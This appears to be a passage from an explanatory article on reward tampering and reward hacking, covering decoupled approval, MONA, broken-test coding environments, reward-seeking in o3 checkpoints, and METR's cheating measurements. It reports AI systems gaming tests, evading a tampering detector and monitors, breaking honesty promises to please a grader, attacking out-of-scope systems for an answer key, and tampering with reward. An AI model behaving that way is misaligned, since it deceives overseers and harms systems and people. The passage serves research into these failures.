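3. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) is Σ_k π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) ÷ π(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π(k | s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so this is zero.

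The corruption therefore drops out on average. In ordinary learning *a* and *k* are the same action, so step 2 fails, and the updates favour actions that lead to a high c(s′).

Suppose the kitchen robot chooses between washing the dishes, which its owner scores at 0.6, and turning a dial, which the owner scores at 0. Turning the dial adds 1 to the next score that arrives. The policy has one adjustable number and currently gives each action a probability of 1/2. The factor ∇ log π is +1/2 when the owner scores turning the dial and −1/2 when the owner scores washing the dishes.

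| Action taken | Action judged | Observed score | Push towards the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | Wash | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Wash | Dial | 0 | 0 |
| Dial | Wash | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Dial | Dial | 1 | +0.5 |

Ordinary learning produces only the rows where the two actions match, which average +0.1, so the robot learns to turn the dial. Decoupled approval produces all four rows equally often. Their average is −0.15, the same as with uncorrupted scores, so the robot learns to wash the dishes.

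The dial in the earlier examples violates the assumption because it replaced the reading with 1 instead of adding to it. The method still works in this small case. The score in the third row becomes 1, its push becomes −0.5, and the average push is −0.075, which is in the right direction and half the size of the untampered push.

A harder case is an action that raises only its own score, which Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing". For example, a robot might talk its owner into approving of dials. Suppose turning the dial adds 1 to the score only when the owner is judging the dial. If *p* is the probability that the robot turns the dial, the dial's observed score averages *p*, and training makes the dial more likely whenever *p* exceeds 0.6. An ordinary learner would favour the dial at any *p*. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.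 They suspect that a guarantee might still hold if such actions are rare enough, which fits this example, but they don't prove it.

Decoupled approval (2020) differs from the decoupled feedback of 2017, in which the agent learns the reward of a randomly chosen state and can compare reports from different places to recognise corrupted evidence. Decoupled approval uses only the current state and compares nothing, but its independent draw removes the incentive to corrupt the evidence. The robot stops benefiting from the dial's false scores but never learns that they are false. The method needs no limit on the number of corrupt states. It instead excludes the mirror house by assuming that corruption adds the same number to every score, which can't reverse their order. If the owner wrongly approves of an action, the robot still learns the mistake.

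### Apples and registers

In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The supervisor was another neural network, already trained on the task with direct access to the true reward. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the supplied feedback by more than 10.

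| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from a reward it can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

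The last row shows how often an agent with nothing to gain knocks the blocks by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with myopic approval, before decoupling was added. The approval agents without decoupling tampered only when their route to the apples brought them next to a register.

The penalty failed even though its detector was accurate at first. The detector caught every tampering episode of an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to evade it, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

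Each result averages only two training runs, though the approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than 3 per cent between runs. The supervisor is a larger limitation, because it knew the task and was always available over about 100 million steps. People couldn't give that much feedback, and with decoupling they would also have to judge actions whose results they never see.

### From blocks to language models

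Later work moved from avatars to language models, which receive rewards from test programs, human ratings or other models. Anthropic has described a study of how a model that exploits loopholes in its training could, in principle, go on to worse behaviour. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took up the myopic half of decoupled approval. An ordinary learner picks the action with the highest

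immediate reward + expected sum of later rewards

whereas a MONA agent picks the action with the highest

immediate reward + an overseer's approval of the action

The overseer looks ahead on the agent's behalf, so the agent can learn long plans, but only ones the overseer expects to turn out well. MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward.

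In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and received a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that were too easy and poor programs that passed them. It received a higher observed reward than the MONA agent, but the MONA agent's programs did better on separate high-quality tests.

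In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the rewritten text alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary learner scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, although the monitor that checked the rewritten text found almost nothing. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, the ordinary learner's performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect its score.

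The third experiment uses Armstrong's grid, in which an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each block and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can increase its total reward by obstructing the camera and pushing in a second block if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead did this, and the MONA agent didn't.

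Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary learner has an incentive to control all its later states and rewards, but a MONA agent's incentive covers only its present state, reward and approval. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, an incentive that decoupled approval was designed to remove. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

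Approval has to come from the overseer's judgement of the plan, not from the plan's results. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task and the copy's score served as approval. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned.

These tasks break the bounded-corruption assumption in a way that REALab does not, because the model writes part of its own reward function. A theorist could keep the corruption function fixed by treating each combination of problem and tests as a separate state. Every state with easy tests would then be corrupt, and the model would choose how often to visit such states. The loan task also breaks the assumption of a known state, because the model decides without seeing the original application.

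Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may reduce performance, since the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. In early 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

### When every test is wrong

Programming tasks are a clear example of the single-step cheating that MONA does not address. The training environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) consists of 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A correct program fails these tests, so a model can earn the reward only by exploiting a loophole in how they run. The instructions hint at the loopholes, so the experiment examines the effects of learning to cheat, not how often models discover cheating unaided.

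The corruption here is fixed but affects every problem, so a limit on the number of corrupt states does not rule anything out. In a choice between a correct program and a cheat, the observed reward is the reverse of the true reward, as in the mirror argument, so no learner could work out from the test results alone that it should not cheat.

A language model has other evidence, however. The problem statement describes what the program should do, and the model has already learned from a great deal of text about programming. Like the stories that Everitt and colleagues recommended, this text provides information about true reward that the faulty tests don't control. A model may therefore be able to recognise a false reward and still pursue it.

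The experiment also trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that describe reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Such training is meant to keep a model that learns to cheat from misbehaving in other ways, but the documents did not prevent this.

### Do trained models aim at reward?

The formal results on tampering assume an agent that maximises some quantity, which for AIXI and the RL agent is observed reward. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with reward need not produce an agent that maximises reward. His test is whether the agent reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. An agent could have this preference without any internal representation of reward.

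Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested a related property in language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its output, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They agree with Turner that a model can earn high reward without being reward-seeking.

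Ordinary observation can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that pursues its developers' goals, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Cohen's agent has the same difficulty distinguishing its distal and proximal hypotheses. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two kinds of model by training two copies of a model on invented documents to change their beliefs, then comparing how the copies behave. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learns the reverse.

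Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints (saved stages) from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, both taken before any safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest and must break the promise to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
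| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Reinforcement learning thus made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted. The later checkpoint often explained its choice in its written reasoning, and it sided with the grader even when it acknowledged the conflict. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent behaves the same way, using the number from the delusion box even though it can see that the number is false.

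A later checkpoint might absorb the invented documents better. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues also set other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. They also found that versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted their behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

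These results count against the claim that reinforcement learning won't produce models that aim at reward. They are consistent with the weaker claim that reward-seeking isn't automatic, since the earlier checkpoint showed little of it and the trend varied between tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose.

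Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a more extreme case in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were open to cheating, to see what a real training run might produce if nobody had worked to prevent cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked systems outside its assignment to obtain an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

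The model's written reasoning was strongly directed at satisfying the grader or getting a high score. In tests without a clear grader, the model appeared to behave as intended. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. It is therefore much closer to the formal RL agent than Turner's argument would suggest, but its horizon is short. Cohen's argument for a takeover needs a long horizon, but the attacks show that an agent can do serious harm within a single episode. The attacks took place in simulations, and Qi and colleagues only tentatively suggest that cheating during training contributed to recent real incidents.

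Reward doesn't fully determine how much a model cheats. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports that training on documents that discuss a model's tendency to cheat, without showing how, can raise or lower the amount of cheating. They describe this work as preliminary. In a formal model, such documents would have to enter through the agent's prior, but the theorems don't cover how text changes a network's prior.

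### An evaluator with a corrupted measure

Cheating also affects tests of models after training. The research organisation METR (2026) estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

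| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, and overestimates it if some cheating went unnoticed. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the corruption isn't a fixed property of each task.

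Here METR is like an agent with a corrupted reward channel, because it observes whether an attempt passed but wants to know whether the model can do the task. It also looked at benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. These sources work like extra observers in decoupled feedback, but they help less if the model also cheated on the other benchmarks.

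METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI reviewed its post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. People monitoring a model couldn't tell whether it had stopped cheating or was hiding its cheating perfectly.
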